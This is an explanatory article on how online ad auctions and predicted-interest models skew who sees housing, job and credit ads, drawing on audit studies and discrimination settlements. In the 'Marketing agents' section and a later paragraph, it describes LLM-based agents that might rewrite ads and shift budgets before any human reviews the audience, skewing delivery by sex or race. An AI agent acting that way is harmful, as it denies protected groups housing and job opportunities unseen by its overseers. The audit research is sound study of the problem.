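# Unintended discrimination in advertising campaigns run by optimising agents

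## How a campaign decides who sees an offer

Unintended discrimination in advertising occurs when people of one race, sex or other group see fewer offers of homes, loans or jobs than other people do, although nobody set out to exclude them. On the large online platforms, software can produce this result by itself. For each opening on a person's screen, Facebook, Instagram and Google choose among the many ads whose advertisers want to reach that person, based largely on price and a prediction of how the person will respond. An advertiser's audience can therefore be lopsided even if the advertiser asked for the widest one possible. Much of the research and litigation concerns Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram and was itself called Facebook until 2021.

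### One apartment ad, from brief to screen

Suppose a property manager has forty new apartments to let in an American city and wants enquiries from anyone who can pay the rent. Before Meta will run an ad, the manager has to choose its creative, audience, objective and budget.

The creative is the text, headline and image or video that people will see. The manager uploads a photograph of a kitchen, writes a headline that includes the monthly rent, and adds a link to a page for booking viewings.

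The manager then has to say who may see the ad. *Discrimination through optimization* (Ali, Sapiezynski and colleagues, 2019), an experimental study of Facebook's ad system, describes the usual options. An advertiser can pick people by age, gender, location and interests, upload a list of existing customers, or ask the platform to find other people who resemble those customers (a "Lookalike Audience"). Advertisers of housing, jobs and credit have far fewer options. In 2019 Facebook settled a group of discrimination cases, some of them brought by clients of the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU). Under the new rules, listed in the ACLU's *Summary of Settlements Between Civil Rights Advocates and Facebook* (2019), these advertisers may not choose people by age, gender or ZIP code, or target an area smaller than a circle of 15 miles' radius. So the manager labels the apartment ad as housing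 and asks for all adults within 15 miles of the city centre.

The objective is the result the campaign is set up to maximise. Facebook's options range from views, to clicks and other engagement, to sales. Our manager wants people to open the booking page and so chooses clicks. The platform's software then searches the audience for people who are likely to click.

Last, the manager sets a budget, say $20 a day, but does not have to set a bid for each person. According to Meta's developer guide *Optimized Cost Per Mille Ads*, the system bids on the advertiser's behalf within the budget, high when showing the ad is likely to bring the chosen result and low when it is not.

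Delivery begins once Meta has approved the ad. When someone inside the 15-mile circle opens Instagram and a slot for an ad comes up, the system holds an auction among the ads whose audiences include that person. According to Instagram's help pages, the ad with the highest total value wins. Total value combines the bid, the estimated action rate (the platform's prediction of how likely this person is to take the action the advertiser wants) and a score for the quality of the ad, so the highest bidder can lose. Platforms also try not to show one person several ads from the same advertiser in quick succession, as Ali and colleagues note, and may spread the budget over the campaign so that it does not run out early.

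The property manager sees almost none of this. Imana, Shen and colleagues (2025) point out in *External Evaluation of Discrimination Mitigation Efforts in Meta's Ad Delivery* that Meta does not tell advertisers what it bid for each person or what it cost to reach each person. Instead, the manager gets running counts of showings, people reached and clicks, which Meta will break down by age, gender and location. Ali and colleagues found no breakdown by race, so the manager could not use the standard reports to check whether Black and white residents were seeing the apartments equally.

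The manager and the platform then adjust the campaign in response to its results. If a photograph of the balcony draws more clicks than one of the kitchen, the manager drops the kitchen photograph. Instagram explains that the platform's predictions improve as more people view the ad, give feedback on it or go on to buy. Meta's *Bidding*, another developer page, also lists an option that lets the platform divide a campaign's money among its "ad sets", each with its own audience. After a couple of weeks, the campaign may differ a good deal from the one the manager launched.

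### Who could see the ad and who did

Targeting is the advertiser's choice of who is eligible to see an ad, and delivery is the platform's choice of which eligible people see it. The second group is often much smaller because budgets are small relative to audiences. Suppose 300,000 eligible adults live inside the manager's circle and the budget is enough to reach 3,000 of them. Delivery leaves out 99 in every 100 people in the circle, even though targeting excluded none of them. Whether the 3,000 resemble the 300,000 depends on bids and predictions that the manager does not control.

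Delivery skew is the difference in demographic make-up between the people eligible to see an ad and the people who saw it. If women are 50% of the first group and 40% of the second, the skew is ten percentage points. Ali and colleagues found skew in real housing ads that they ran on Facebook with the same targeting and budget but different creative. Some of the ads went to an audience more than 72% Black, others to one only a little over 51% Black. The researchers cautioned that their results might not apply to housing ads in general, but they did not need a large or unusual set of ads to find the effect.

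The size of a skew depends on whether one counts impressions or reach. An impression is one showing of an ad to one person, while reach is the number of different people who saw the ad at least once. Suppose 500 men see the apartment ad once each and 100 women see it five times each. Men and women receive 500 impressions each, but women make up only a sixth of the people who learned about the apartments. Ali and colleagues used reach for this sort of comparison. A 2022 settlement between Meta and the US Justice Department uses impressions, and Imana and colleagues object that a platform could improve its figures under such a rule by showing an ad repeatedly to the same people.

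The baseline also matters, because a campaign could pass against one and fail against another. The 2022 settlement compares an ad's impressions with all the ad impressions that eligible people received over the previous thirty days, so a person who scrolls for hours counts for more than one who looks in once a week. Corpus and Koenecke (2026), in *Into the Unknown*, used population shares instead. They worked with a state agency that wanted its Google ads to reach men and women equally, in proportion to the state's population.

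### When skew is discrimination

Delivery skew can be measured, but calling it discrimination is a moral or legal judgement. Ali and colleagues found that an ad about bodybuilding could go to an audience more than 80% male, and one about cosmetics to an audience more than 90% female. Few people would call either a wrong. Corpus and Koenecke describe skew as an expected feature of platforms that steer ads toward the people most likely to respond. There is a real case for this steering, because it spares users ads they don't want and saves advertisers money they would waste. But Corpus and Koenecke also write that in housing, employment and credit, skew "can amount to discrimination".

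An ad campaign can be legal and still raise moral concerns. Corpus and Koenecke studied ads that offered information and grants to people starting small businesses, and found that the ads were shown disproportionately to men. According to Corpus and Koenecke, anti-discrimination law does not cover such public-service ads. The agency was still concerned, because women already owned fewer of the state's businesses than men and it did not want to widen the gap.

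In legal arguments about advertising, a protected class is a group that shares a trait, such as race or sex, on which the law forbids discrimination. The federal Fair Housing Act covers race, colour, religion, sex, disability, familial status and national origin. A proxy is permitted data that carries information about such a trait. Postcodes are the standard example, because an address is good evidence of a person's race where neighbourhoods are segregated.

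Disparate treatment means treating people differently because of a protected trait, as a landlord would by telling a platform to hide an ad from Black users. Disparate impact means that a neutral practice burdens a protected class more than others without sufficient justification. A landlord who buys the cheapest clicks, and so reaches hardly any Black residents, raises a question of disparate impact, though proving it takes much more than a lopsided audience. The Justice Department alleged both when it sued Meta over housing ads in 2022. It claimed that Meta had deliberately classified users by protected traits and built algorithms that relied on those traits, and that the algorithms affected users differently depending on their protected class. Meta settled at once, so neither claim went to trial.

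Housing, credit and jobs matter most partly because so much else in a person's life depends on them, and partly because the harm is so hard to notice. When the US Department of Housing and Urban Development brought its own charge against Facebook, its secretary, Ben Carson, likened limiting someone's housing choices by computer to "slamming a door in someone's face" (HUD, 2019). Unlike a person turned away at the door, someone who never saw the apartment ad does not know that there was an apartment, has no refusal to complain about, and cannot compare notes with a neighbour who did see the ad.

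Older safeguards do not help much here. After losing a fair housing suit, The New York Times began screening its housing ads for phrases such as "whites only" and code words such as "near churches". That works when the exclusion is in the wording, but the apartment ad, which describes a kitchen and a rent, would pass, because any exclusion would be in who received it. Facebook agreed in 2019 to set up a page where users can search all current housing ads, including ones that never appeared in their own feeds. This is a partial remedy at best, since it helps people who already suspect that they are missing something. In *Manipulating Opportunity*, a law review article about job advertising, Kim (2020) argues that regulators should oversee the algorithms in advance, because such cases are difficult to identify and prove after the fact.

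### From excluded groups to skewed delivery

Public concern began with targeting. In October 2016 the investigative news organisation ProPublica bought an ad in Facebook's housing categories, aimed it at people who were house hunting, and used the platform's own menu to exclude anyone with an "affinity" for African-American, Asian-American or Hispanic people. Facebook approved the ad 15 minutes later. The company said an "Ethnic Affinity" was not a race, because it did not ask members their race and assigned affinities from the pages and posts they had liked. It added that advertisers had legitimate uses for the option, such as comparing an English-language campaign with a Spanish one. ProPublica soon clarified that its ad had not been for housing itself, which weakens the test somewhat because it did not show that Facebook would approve the same exclusion in an ad for a home.

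Two weeks after the story, Facebook said it would stop advertisers from filtering by ethnicity in housing, employment or credit ads, according to the news report *Facebook tweaks race-based ad targeting policy* (2016). A year later, ProPublica submitted an ad for a fictional apartment with the same three exclusions, and Facebook approved it within minutes. The only changes the reporters could find were that "Ethnic Affinity" had become "Multicultural Affinity" and had moved from the "Demographics" menu to "Behaviors". Facebook also approved dozens more rental ads, including one that excluded people interested in wheelchair ramps and one that used location as a proxy for race by targeting only Brooklyn ZIP codes with white majorities. Facebook blamed a technical failure in its enforcement.

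The settlements of March 2019 removed most of these options, so housing, job and credit advertisers had far fewer ways to exclude a group on purpose. The settlements limited targeting by age, gender and location and, as ProPublica reported, cut the interest categories open to these advertisers from several thousand to a few hundred.

HUD charged Facebook nine days later. It repeated the complaints about targeting and also alleged that Facebook used protected traits to decide who saw an ad, whether the advertiser wanted a broad audience or a narrow one. HUD argued that the system may recreate the groups the law protects by grouping people who behave alike and predicting their responses. Facebook replied that HUD had "no evidence" that delivery played any such part. Experiments that Ali and colleagues published the same year supplied some evidence that it did. In the 2022 settlement, Meta agreed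 to build the Variance Reduction System to bring the people who see a housing ad closer in make-up to the people eligible to see it. The settlement included court oversight, which the Justice Department expected to last until 27 June 2026.

### Marketing agents

Throughout this history, a person ran the campaign for the advertiser, but that is changing. A marketing agent is software, usually built on a language model, that plans, launches and adjusts campaigns with little human input. Amazon announced a connection for such agents in February 2026, and *Introducing the Amazon Ads MCP Server* (Despins, 2026) presents it as a foundation for new ways of running campaigns. In July Meta opened its own connection to any developer with a Meta app. *Meta's ads MCP server is now available for developers* (Levitan and Patel, 2026) explains that an outside AI application can now create and edit campaigns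 and audiences and read the results, within limits that developers or account holders can set. Meta's auction still works as before and treats an ad the same way whether it came from software or a person. But the agent now makes some of the advertiser's decisions. It may write the headline for the forty apartments, choose among the audiences that the housing rules allow, and shift money toward whichever version is drawing the cheapest clicks, all before anyone at the property company has looked at who is seeing the ad.

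## How auction prices and predicted interest skew delivery

Even without an agent, two parts of the platform's auction can skew the audience for the forty apartments. One is the prediction of how likely each person is to respond. The other is the price that rival advertisers will pay for that person's attention. Both enter through the rule that Meta uses to rank the ads competing for a slot, which Imana and colleagues give as:

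total value = advertiser bid × estimated action rate + ad quality score

The bid is what the advertiser would pay for one result, such as a click. The value of a single impression is the bid multiplied by the chance of that result. If the bid is $10 a click and Meta estimates that a resident has a 2% chance of clicking, showing the ad to that resident is worth 20 cents. *Towards Fairness in Personalized Ads Using Impression Variance Aware Reinforcement Learning* (Timmaraju, Zeng and colleagues, 2023), written by Meta staff, describes the same rule as the sum of two terms. These are the monetary value of the impression and a "quality bid", which represents the user's experience of the ad.

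Facebook said in 2020, in a post quoted by Social Media Today, that its models calculate the estimated action rate from a person's activity on and off Facebook, the ad's content, the time of day it would appear and how people have interacted with ads. Meta's *Bidding overview*, a developer page updated in June 2026, gives the example of an app campaign delivered to people who are more likely to install the app. Even without looking up anyone's race or sex, the platform can make different forecasts for men and women if they differ on average in the pages they visit and the ads they click.

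The quality score is harder to define because Facebook and its observers have described it in different ways. Ali and colleagues report that in 2019 Facebook defined quality and relevance as how interesting or useful it expected a given user to find the ad, so this term was also a prediction about the individual user. Imana and colleagues describe it as an estimate of the overall quality of the ad's content. The examples below keep the quality score the same for everyone.

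### Two auctions for the apartment ad

Suppose the manager bids $10 a click and the ad's quality score is 0.05. These figures are invented to keep the arithmetic simple, and the bid is far higher than most real ones. The strongest rival ad has a total value of 0.22 for both men and women. Meta's models predict that men will click on the apartment ad 2% of the time and women 1.5% of the time. For a man, the ad's total value is 10 × 0.02 + 0.05 = 0.25, which beats the rival. For a woman, it is 10 × 0.015 + 0.05 = 0.20, which loses. Only men see the ad, even though the predicted click rate for women is three quarters of the rate for men.

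If men and women instead both have an estimated action rate of 2%, the ad is worth 0.25 for everyone. But a furniture shop that sells mostly to women has raised the best competing value for women to 0.30, while the best competing value for men is 0.20. The apartment ad again reaches only men. The manager treated men and women alike, and Meta's forecasts were the same for both, but a company unrelated to housing changed who sees the ad.

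A higher bid would fix this second case. At $12.50 a click the ad ties with the furniture shop at 0.30, and at $13 its value is 0.31, enough to win the auctions for women as well as men. But the manager would pay more for some impressions, so the same budget would buy fewer. A manager who watches only the cost per click has no reason to raise the bid.

In real delivery, the skew is a matter of degree. Meta makes its predictions for individuals, and many women will have higher estimated action rates than many men. The rivals also change from one auction to the next, as campaigns start, stop or hold money back for later in the day. Suppose the best rival's value, instead of being fixed at 0.22, is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0.10 and 0.30. The ad from the first example, worth 0.25 for men and 0.20 for women, now wins three-quarters of the auctions for men and half of those for women.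 If men and women come up equally often, the audience is 60% men. If the range narrows to 0.18 to 0.26, the same ad wins seven-eighths of the auctions for men and a quarter of those for women, and the audience is 78% men. The skew can therefore grow or shrink from week to week while the ad and the predictions stay the same.

Price and prediction also affect each other. Ali and colleagues quote Facebook's advice to advertisers that an ad with a higher relevance score costs less to deliver. In the auction formula, a high estimated action rate can make up for a lower bid, so an advertiser can win a person who seems interested for less money. An advertiser looking for cheap clicks is in effect looking for people whom the platform predicts will click and few other advertisers are bidding for.

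This kind of skew can occur even when the prediction is right. Women may in fact click on the apartment ad 1.5% of the time. Corpus and Koenecke list real differences in engagement as a separate cause of skew, alongside predicted relevance and competition. They cite a finding by Baumann and colleagues that when groups engage at different rates, equal delivery makes the system perform worse even if its predictions are perfect. Making the audience even would then mean giving up some clicks. If the prediction is wrong, the skew loses the advertiser clicks and also keeps women from seeing the ad. The make-up of the audience is the same in both cases, so an outsider cannot use it to work out which has occurred.

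### Why men saw more of a science careers ad

The best-known evidence on price comes from *Algorithmic Bias?* (Lambrecht and Tucker, 2019), published in *Management Science*. Lambrecht and Tucker worked with a small website about careers in science, technology, engineering and mathematics (STEM) to advertise it on Facebook in 191 countries. The ad offered "Information about STEM careers" beside a picture representing the different fields, and it targeted men and women aged 18 and over. In a separate survey of 152 Americans, men and women rated themselves about equally likely to click on it. The website offered at most 20 cents a click for both men and women. In 29 countries, most of them wealthy, the ad did not reach 5,000 viewers within a week at that price, so the website raised its offer to as much as 60 cents.

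Facebook showed the ad over 20% more often to men than to women, with about 2.5 million impressions for men and 2.0 million for women across all countries. The gap was small among the youngest adults and much wider among people in the middle of their careers. Men aged 25 to 34 received about a third more impressions than women of the same age, and men aged 35 to 44 received about 45% more. The gap in the number of people reached was wider still, because women who saw the ad tended to see it more times than men did.

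Women who saw the ad clicked on it more often than men, 0.167% of the time against 0.131%, so a lack of interest probably doesn't explain why it was shown to fewer women. Women were also plentiful on Facebook, where they made up 54% of American users and were more active than men. Lambrecht and Tucker also considered whether the software had learned local prejudice about women and work. They compared the results with World Bank figures on women's education, employment and legal equality by country, and found no consistent relationship. This check is weaker than the others because the World Bank had figures for only 42 to 90 of the countries, depending on the measure, and the researchers grouped the countries without figures with those that scored below the median.

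The remaining explanation was price. Facebook at the time gave advertisers a suggested bid for each group they might target, and Lambrecht and Tucker collected these suggestions by country, age and gender. The average suggested bid was 45 cents, and bids for women were about 5 cents higher than bids for men. The premium was largest for women between 25 and 44, the ages at which the ad had missed women most often. A website that bid 20 cents for everyone would therefore lose a larger share of the auctions for women than for men.

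The website paid almost exactly the same for a click from a woman as for a click from a man, about 12 cents, which seems inconsistent with women being more expensive to advertise to. Lambrecht and Tucker suggest that the fixed maximum bid hid the premium, because the website won the cheap auctions for women and paid nothing for the expensive ones it lost. This explanation is reasonable, but they could not observe the lost auctions, and they call their result on rival bids "suggestive rather than conclusive". They also tested only one ad and did not assign people to see it at random.

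Data that Lambrecht and Tucker obtained from an online retailer help explain why other advertisers would pay extra to reach women. The retailer sold items such as coat racks and picture frames, and ran matching campaigns for men and women. Women who clicked on its ads were more likely than men to add something to their basket. Such a retailer can afford to pay more for a woman's click, and a careers website that earns nothing from the visit cannot easily match that price. Tucker told *Scientific American* that the problem would also affect ads for housing, insurance or banking jobs, because "a cost-minimizing algorithm will choose not to show ads to" women (*Science Career Ads Are Disproportionately Seen by Men*).

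Economists have often hoped that competition would reduce discrimination. Gary Becker argued that employers who refuse to hire a group leave good workers available at low wages, so less prejudiced firms gain by hiring them. Lambrecht and Tucker point out that advertising reverses this incentive, because the neglected group is more expensive to reach. An advertiser who insists on reaching men and women equally therefore pays more than one who accepts the cheapest audience. They add that making the platform's code public would not have warned a regulator, who would have found only a program designed to save advertisers money.

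They repeated the campaign in the United States on three other services. Google's display network showed the ad 38,000 times to men and 26,817 times to women, Twitter 66,243 times to men and 52,363 times to women, and Instagram 9,595 times to men and 1,560 times to women. On Instagram, unlike on Facebook, men were also more likely to click, and a click from a woman cost $1.74, compared with 95 cents for a man. High prices and low predicted interest may both have reduced how often Instagram showed the ad to women. Each campaign cost less than $200, so the results are better evidence that the problem exists outside Facebook than of its size on any one service.

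Lambrecht and Tucker then tried to correct the imbalance by running a separate campaign for each sex, but Facebook rejected the ads. Its rules against discrimination did not allow an employment ad to exclude men or women, even to balance an audience that the platform had skewed.

### How the size of a budget changes the audience

Ali and colleagues tested the price explanation by experiment, as part of a larger study in which they ran hundreds of ads on Facebook, collected millions of impressions and spent more than $8,500. In each experiment they ran several ads at the same time with the same targeting, varied one feature and compared the people reached. For many of the tests they generated 20 lists, each containing a million random North American phone numbers. Facebook matched about 220,000 users to each list, and these separate but similar audiences kept copies of an ad from bidding against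 each other. Most ads had clicks as their objective and a budget of $20 a day, and typically ran for six hours. Facebook reported the gender of the people reached, and the researchers estimated race from location, using audiences of North Carolina voters in which Black and white people came from different parts of the state.

The researchers ran the same ad with daily budgets of $1, $2, $5, $10, $20 and $50 to isolate the effect of budget. The audience was over 55% men at very low budgets and under 45% men at high ones. They ran the test once on the phone-number lists and once on all adult users in the United States, and found the same pattern both times. The correlation between budget and the share of men was stronger in the national audience (−0.88, against −0.73 on the lists), perhaps because Facebook had more people to choose from.

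The second auction example shows how this could happen. An ad with a very small budget stays in the cheap auctions, while a larger budget lets it compete for people whom other advertisers also want. The experiment improves on the STEM study in two ways. Ali and colleagues changed only the budget, so they know it caused the difference. Facebook also did the bidding, so the skew cannot be a side effect of one fixed maximum bid. Price is the best explanation of the result, but they could not see the bids to confirm it.

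Advertisers who test many versions of an ad often give each one a small budget. A marketing agent that divides $20 a day equally among ten versions of the apartment ad gives each of them $2, close to the bottom of the budget range in which Ali and colleagues found the largest share of men in the audience.

### How the picture selects the audience

Two ads with the same budget, running at the same hour and open to the same people, can reach different audiences, and price cannot explain the difference. To investigate why, Ali and colleagues changed the creative, starting from their ads for bodybuilding and cosmetics. The bodybuilding ads had gone mostly to men and the cosmetics ads mostly to women, although the researchers had not targeted either by gender.

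They then reduced each ad to a link and a blank white image, and put the other parts back one at a time. The link's destination alone had a small effect. The audience was 48% men for the bare bodybuilding.com ad and 40% men for the bare elle.com ad. Adding the headline and text made little difference, but the original skew came back when the researchers restored the picture.

Next they exchanged the pictures. An ad with a cosmetics picture and bodybuilding text still went mostly to women, while an ad with a bodybuilding picture and cosmetics text came closest to an even split. In another test they exchanged the pictures while the campaigns were live, after the original ads had run for about six and a half hours. Within an hour the two audiences had almost swapped. Men and women clicked on the ads at much the same rates as before, so a change in viewers' behaviour was unlikely to have caused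 the swap.

The skew also appeared as soon as an ad started running, before many people could respond. Ali and colleagues suspected that Facebook's software was automatically classifying the pictures and using the results to choose an audience. To test this, they took ten pictures, five stereotypically of interest to men and five to women, and made a copy of each that was 98% transparent. The copies looked like plain white squares on Facebook, but their files still contained the pictures.

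The researchers ran the ten visible pictures, the ten invisible copies and five truly blank squares at the same time, with identical headlines, text and links. On the phone-number lists, men made up more than 43% of the audience for ads with masculine pictures and 39% for ads with feminine pictures. The gap widened to 58% and 44% when the ads were open to all adult users in the United States. The invisible copies reached about the same share of men as the visible pictures, with no detectable difference for either the masculine or the feminine ones.

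The invisible versions all looked like the same white square to people, who therefore had no reason to respond differently to one than to another. Only software that processed the file could tell the squares apart. The test therefore shows that Facebook's system predicted who would be interested in a picture, and delivered the ad accordingly, without any viewer having reacted to that picture. A more innocent account of delivery skew, in which the platform first shows an ad to a fair sample of people and then follows their clicks, cannot explain why the invisible pictures went to different audiences.

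The experiment does not show how the software came to link certain pictures with men and others with women. Clicks on earlier ads are a likely source, in which case other people's reactions to those ads did play a part. Ali and colleagues also could not tell whether the classifier read the hidden picture directly or found enough detail in the nearly white image that Facebook made from it.

With clicks as the objective, Facebook increased the contrast of the transparent pictures and made them visible, which would have spoiled the experiment. The researchers therefore used the Reach objective, which asks the platform to show the ad to as many people as possible, but the audiences were still skewed. In 2019, then, a property manager could not have relied on switching from clicks to Reach to avoid predictions about interest.

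### Ads for jobs and homes

Ali and colleagues also ran ads for lists of the year's best albums. The audience was 80% white for the country music list, 13% white for the hip-hop list and 45% white for a general list. If people's tastes really do differ in this way, one could argue, as they note, that the system was working as it should, but that argument is harder to make for job ads.

They advertised eleven kinds of work, including lawyer, nurse, janitor and artificial intelligence developer, with links to listings on a real job site. For each job they made five versions of the ad. Four had a photograph of a white man, a white woman, a Black man or a Black woman, and the fifth showed no people. The ads ran for 24 hours with the same target audience and bidding strategy. In the most extreme cases, the audience that saw the ads was 90% male and 72% white for lumber jobs, 85% female for supermarket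 cashier jobs, and 75% Black for taxi driver jobs. The janitor ads reached an audience that was more than 65% female and more than 75% Black.

Competition for women or for white users cannot account for these differences, because the lumber and taxi ads had the same eligible audience at the same time, the same rivals and the same budget. If Facebook had ignored the ads' content, any skew in who saw them would have been the same for both. Chance is not a good explanation either. Eleven jobs make 55 possible pairs, and a few would probably differ by luck, but most still differed under a much stricter significance test that allowed for the number of comparisons.

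The job ads are hard to compare because the jobs differ. More men than women may want to work in lumber, or have the experience for it, and a system that predicted this correctly would produce a skewed audience even if its predictions were unbiased. Later researchers addressed this by pairing ads for jobs or colleges with similar requirements.

The housing ads are less open to that objection. Ali and colleagues advertised cheap and luxury homes for rent and for sale in North Carolina, along with an ordinary ad linking to Google for comparison. They ran every ad twice, first showing it to white voters from one part of the state and Black voters from another, then switching the two areas. Otherwise, a local preference for cheap houses in Charlotte, for example, could have looked like a racial difference. They found little skew by gender. The racial gap was widest between luxury rentals, whose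 audience was an estimated 27% white, and cheap houses for sale, whose audience was an estimated 49% white.

The evidence of skew is the gap of more than 20 percentage points between ads that ran together. The first figure, an audience that was 73% Black, does not show skew on its own, even though the researchers had uploaded equal numbers of Black and white voters. The ad that linked to Google reached a similar audience. Not every voter uses Facebook, and the two groups may be online at different times, so equal lists do not guarantee an equal supply of people to advertise to. Ali and colleagues could not say whether the gap was due to the price, the picture or the choice between renting and buying.

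### What has changed since 2019

Later work on delivery skew builds on these two studies, but they describe Facebook as it was several years ago. Lambrecht and Tucker collected their price data in 2016 and note that Facebook has since changed its reporting, making the same data harder to gather. A researcher repeating that part of the study today would have to infer the prices from the results of real campaigns.

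The targeting limits that Facebook accepted in March 2019 did not alter the auction. Ali and colleagues expected the limits to make delivery more important, because an employer who can no longer narrow an audience by age, gender or postcode has to start with a larger one, which leaves more of the selection to the platform. The experiments support this, since budget and picture both had stronger effects among all American users than on the smaller lists.

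Meta later changed the auction itself. By 2023, according to Timmaraju and colleagues, it was using its Variance Reduction System to adjust the bid in the total value formula for housing ads, for all users in the United States. It later extended the system to job and credit ads. The figures for lumber, taxi and housing ads remain good evidence of what the auction does when nothing corrects it, but because of this change they do not estimate how Facebook would now deliver a properly labelled ad in the United States. The system does not adjust ads outside housing, jobs and credit unless the advertiser chooses to label them as one of the three, and it does not apply to other companies' platforms.

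More recently, Corpus and Koenecke studied one of those other platforms. They worked with a state agency that ran two Google Search campaigns for its small-business website over 31 weeks in 2024. The campaigns had the same settings, except that one told Google to maximise clicks and the other told it to maximise conversions, defined here as a further click on the website that showed real interest in its services. Among people whom Google labelled as male or female, men received 55% of the impressions in the first campaign and 48.6% in the second. Men were more likely to click on the ad, while women were slightly more likely to go on to a conversion, so the choice of objective may have affected which group the system favoured. The researchers could not confirm this from outside Google, and the second campaign did not consistently favour women from week to week.

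The price difference also persisted. In early 2025, Corpus and Koenecke ran some campaigns for men only and others for women only. A thousand impressions cost more when the viewers were women, whether the objective was clicks or conversions.

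## Separating bias from differences in qualification with paired advertisements

The job ads that Ali and colleagues compared called for different skills, so differences in experience or interest might explain some of the skew they found. That explanation might also serve as a legal defence, because Title VII, the federal law against employment discrimination, allows advertisers to prefer people with the qualifications a job requires. If the law covers platforms, which is unsettled, Facebook could argue that its software was only doing the same. In *Auditing for Discrimination in Algorithms Delivering Job Ads*, Imana, Korolova and Heidemann (2021) designed a test that controls for qualifications.

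### How a paired-ad audit works

A paired-ad audit runs two comparable ads at the same time to the same audience and compares who sees each. Imana and colleagues began by looking for two employers that wanted the same kind of worker but had very different workforces. Domino's, the pizza chain, and Instacart, a grocery delivery service, were both hiring drivers in North Carolina, with similar requirements. About 98% of Domino's drivers were men, while more than half of Instacart's were women. (The Domino's figure comes from a pay report on some of its British stores, so it is only a rough guide to North Carolina.)

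The researchers then built an audience from North Carolina's voter records, with roughly equal numbers of men and women. Unlike Facebook, LinkedIn does not report viewers' gender, so they inferred it from location, as Ali and colleagues had done with race. They uploaded men from half of the state's counties and women from the other half, and later swapped the two.

The ads were deliberately plain, with gender-neutral text and either a company logo or a picture of an office. Both ads in a pair started at the same time, with the same objective and a one-day budget of $50 each.

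The result of the test is the difference between the share of women in one ad's audience and the share in the other's. Neither share has to be 50%. Suppose 500 men and 500 women who could do the driving job are online, and a cosmetics company is outbidding both employers for half of the women. Each driver ad can now reach 500 men and 250 women, so each audience should be about a third women. The competing bids affect both ads equally, as do the hour of the day, the advertiser's targeting and the number of qualified women online. If the pizza ad's audience is 25% women and the grocery ad's is 45%, none of these factors can easily explain the 20-point gap. The remaining explanation is that the platform's software treated the two ads differently, although they differed in little except the employer's name and the page they linked to.

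To check that a gap is larger than chance would produce, the researchers divide it by its standard error:

Z = (s₁ − s₂) / √[s(1 − s)(1/n₁ + 1/n₂)]

Here s₁ and s₂ are the shares of women in the two audiences, s is the share in both combined, and n₁ and n₂ are the audience sizes. A Z above 1.96 counts as significant. In one LinkedIn run, among impressions for which gender could be inferred, women accounted for 233 of 474 (49%) for the Domino's ad and 232 of 426 (54%) for the Instacart ad. The gap is about five points, but Z is only 1.59, so chance remains a reasonable explanation.

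### Job ads on Facebook and LinkedIn

Imana and colleagues ran the test in February 2021 with three pairs of jobs. Besides the driving jobs, they advertised software engineering jobs at Nvidia and Netflix in the San Francisco area. Women held 35% of technical jobs at Netflix and perhaps as few as 14% at Nvidia. The third pair was sales jobs at Reeds Jewelers and at Leith Automotive, a car dealer, both in North Carolina. For this pair they used national figures, in which women made up 62% of sales staff in jewellery shops and about 18% in car dealerships.

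They tested each pair on three audiences on each platform, using the "conversions" objective, which aims the ad at people likely to act on it. On Facebook, all nine runs showed a significant gap, and the employer with more women on its staff had more women in its audience. The Z scores ranged from 11 to 23, far beyond the threshold. Imana and colleagues charted the gaps without giving their values, so the figures below are estimates based on the Z scores and audience sizes.

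| Pair of jobs | Facebook gap, conversions | Facebook gap, Reach | Significant runs on LinkedIn |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drivers (Instacart, Domino's) | 21–23 points | 1–5 points | 0 of 3 |
| Engineers (Netflix, Nvidia) | 12–17 points | 2–3 points | 0 of 3 |
| Sales staff (Reeds, Leith) | 20–39 points | 2–8 points | 1 of 3 |

The Reach column comes from a second round on Facebook, in which the researchers used the Reach objective instead. The gaps shrank a great deal, though seven of the nine were still significant. An employer who asks for likely applicants therefore seems to get much more skew than one who asks for reach. But the employer does not cause all of the skew, since some remained when the researchers had not asked Facebook to find people who would respond.

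Only one of the nine LinkedIn runs produced a significant gap, and with a Z of 2.15 that marginal result is weak evidence of a real difference. The paper is also unclear about the gap's direction. It calls the result the opposite of what the researchers expected, then says that the jewellery ad reached more women, which is what they had expected.

The contrast shows that a platform can deliver job ads without skew as large as Facebook's, but not that LinkedIn's delivery had no skew. LinkedIn's audiences were much smaller, with between 349 and 936 impressions per ad. In the runs for which the researchers give a breakdown, LinkedIn withheld the location of roughly a third to two-fifths of those impressions. A five-point gap in samples of that size could easily have passed for chance, although a 20-point gap would have been obvious.

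### What matching cannot rule out

The paired design controls for differences in qualification but not for differences in interest. Two driving jobs can require the same licence but differ in hours, pay or safety at night, and men and women may weigh these differently. They may also know one of the brands better. If men clicked on Domino's ads more often than women in the past, software trained on those clicks would send the next Domino's ad to men. Korolova accepted this possibility, telling The Intercept (2021) that "skew due to prior user behavior observed by Facebook is possible". In her view, Facebook would then be overruling an advertiser who had asked for a broad audience.

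The design also depends on the paired jobs being alike. Piotr Sapiezynski, who worked with Korolova on the 2019 experiments but not on this one, praised the driver test in MIT Technology Review's *Facebook's ad algorithms are still excluding women from seeing jobs* (2021). He thought the difference between delivering pizza and delivering groceries was negligible, but acknowledged that some people could see selling cars and selling jewellery as different skills. The 39-point gap came from the sales pair, so the case against Facebook is safer if it relies on the driver and engineer pairs.

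Competition may not cancel out perfectly either. Suppose Facebook expects men and women alike to respond better to the grocery ad, so that its total value is 0.25 and the pizza ad's is 0.20. Suppose too that women are more expensive to reach, with the best rival's value equally likely to fall anywhere from 0.10 to 0.30 for men and from 0.15 to 0.35 for women. The grocery ad wins three-quarters of the auctions for men and half of those for women, so its audience is 40% women. The pizza ad wins half of the auctions for men and a quarter of those for women, so its audience is 33% women. The audiences differ by seven points even though the software made no distinction between men and women. This effect could account for some of the smaller gaps, but it is a poor explanation for the whole pattern, because the employer with more women would have to be the more attractive one in all three pairs,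 and by a wide margin.

A gap between the paired ads shows that Facebook steered men and women toward different employers, but not that it showed women fewer job ads overall. A woman who sees the Instacart ad but not the Domino's one has still heard about a driving job. Her loss depends on how the two jobs compare, and the researchers chose them to be as similar as possible.

### College ads and race

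The same team later applied the method to a case where the two offers were less likely to be equally good. For-profit colleges in the United States have a record of misleading recruitment, and their students tend to earn less and default on more loans than comparable students elsewhere. Black students made up 25% of their enrolment in 2022, compared with 14% at public colleges. *Auditing for Racial Discrimination in the Delivery of Education Ads* (Imana, Korolova and Heidemann, 2024) examined whether Meta's software would reproduce this difference when it delivered ads for both types of college.

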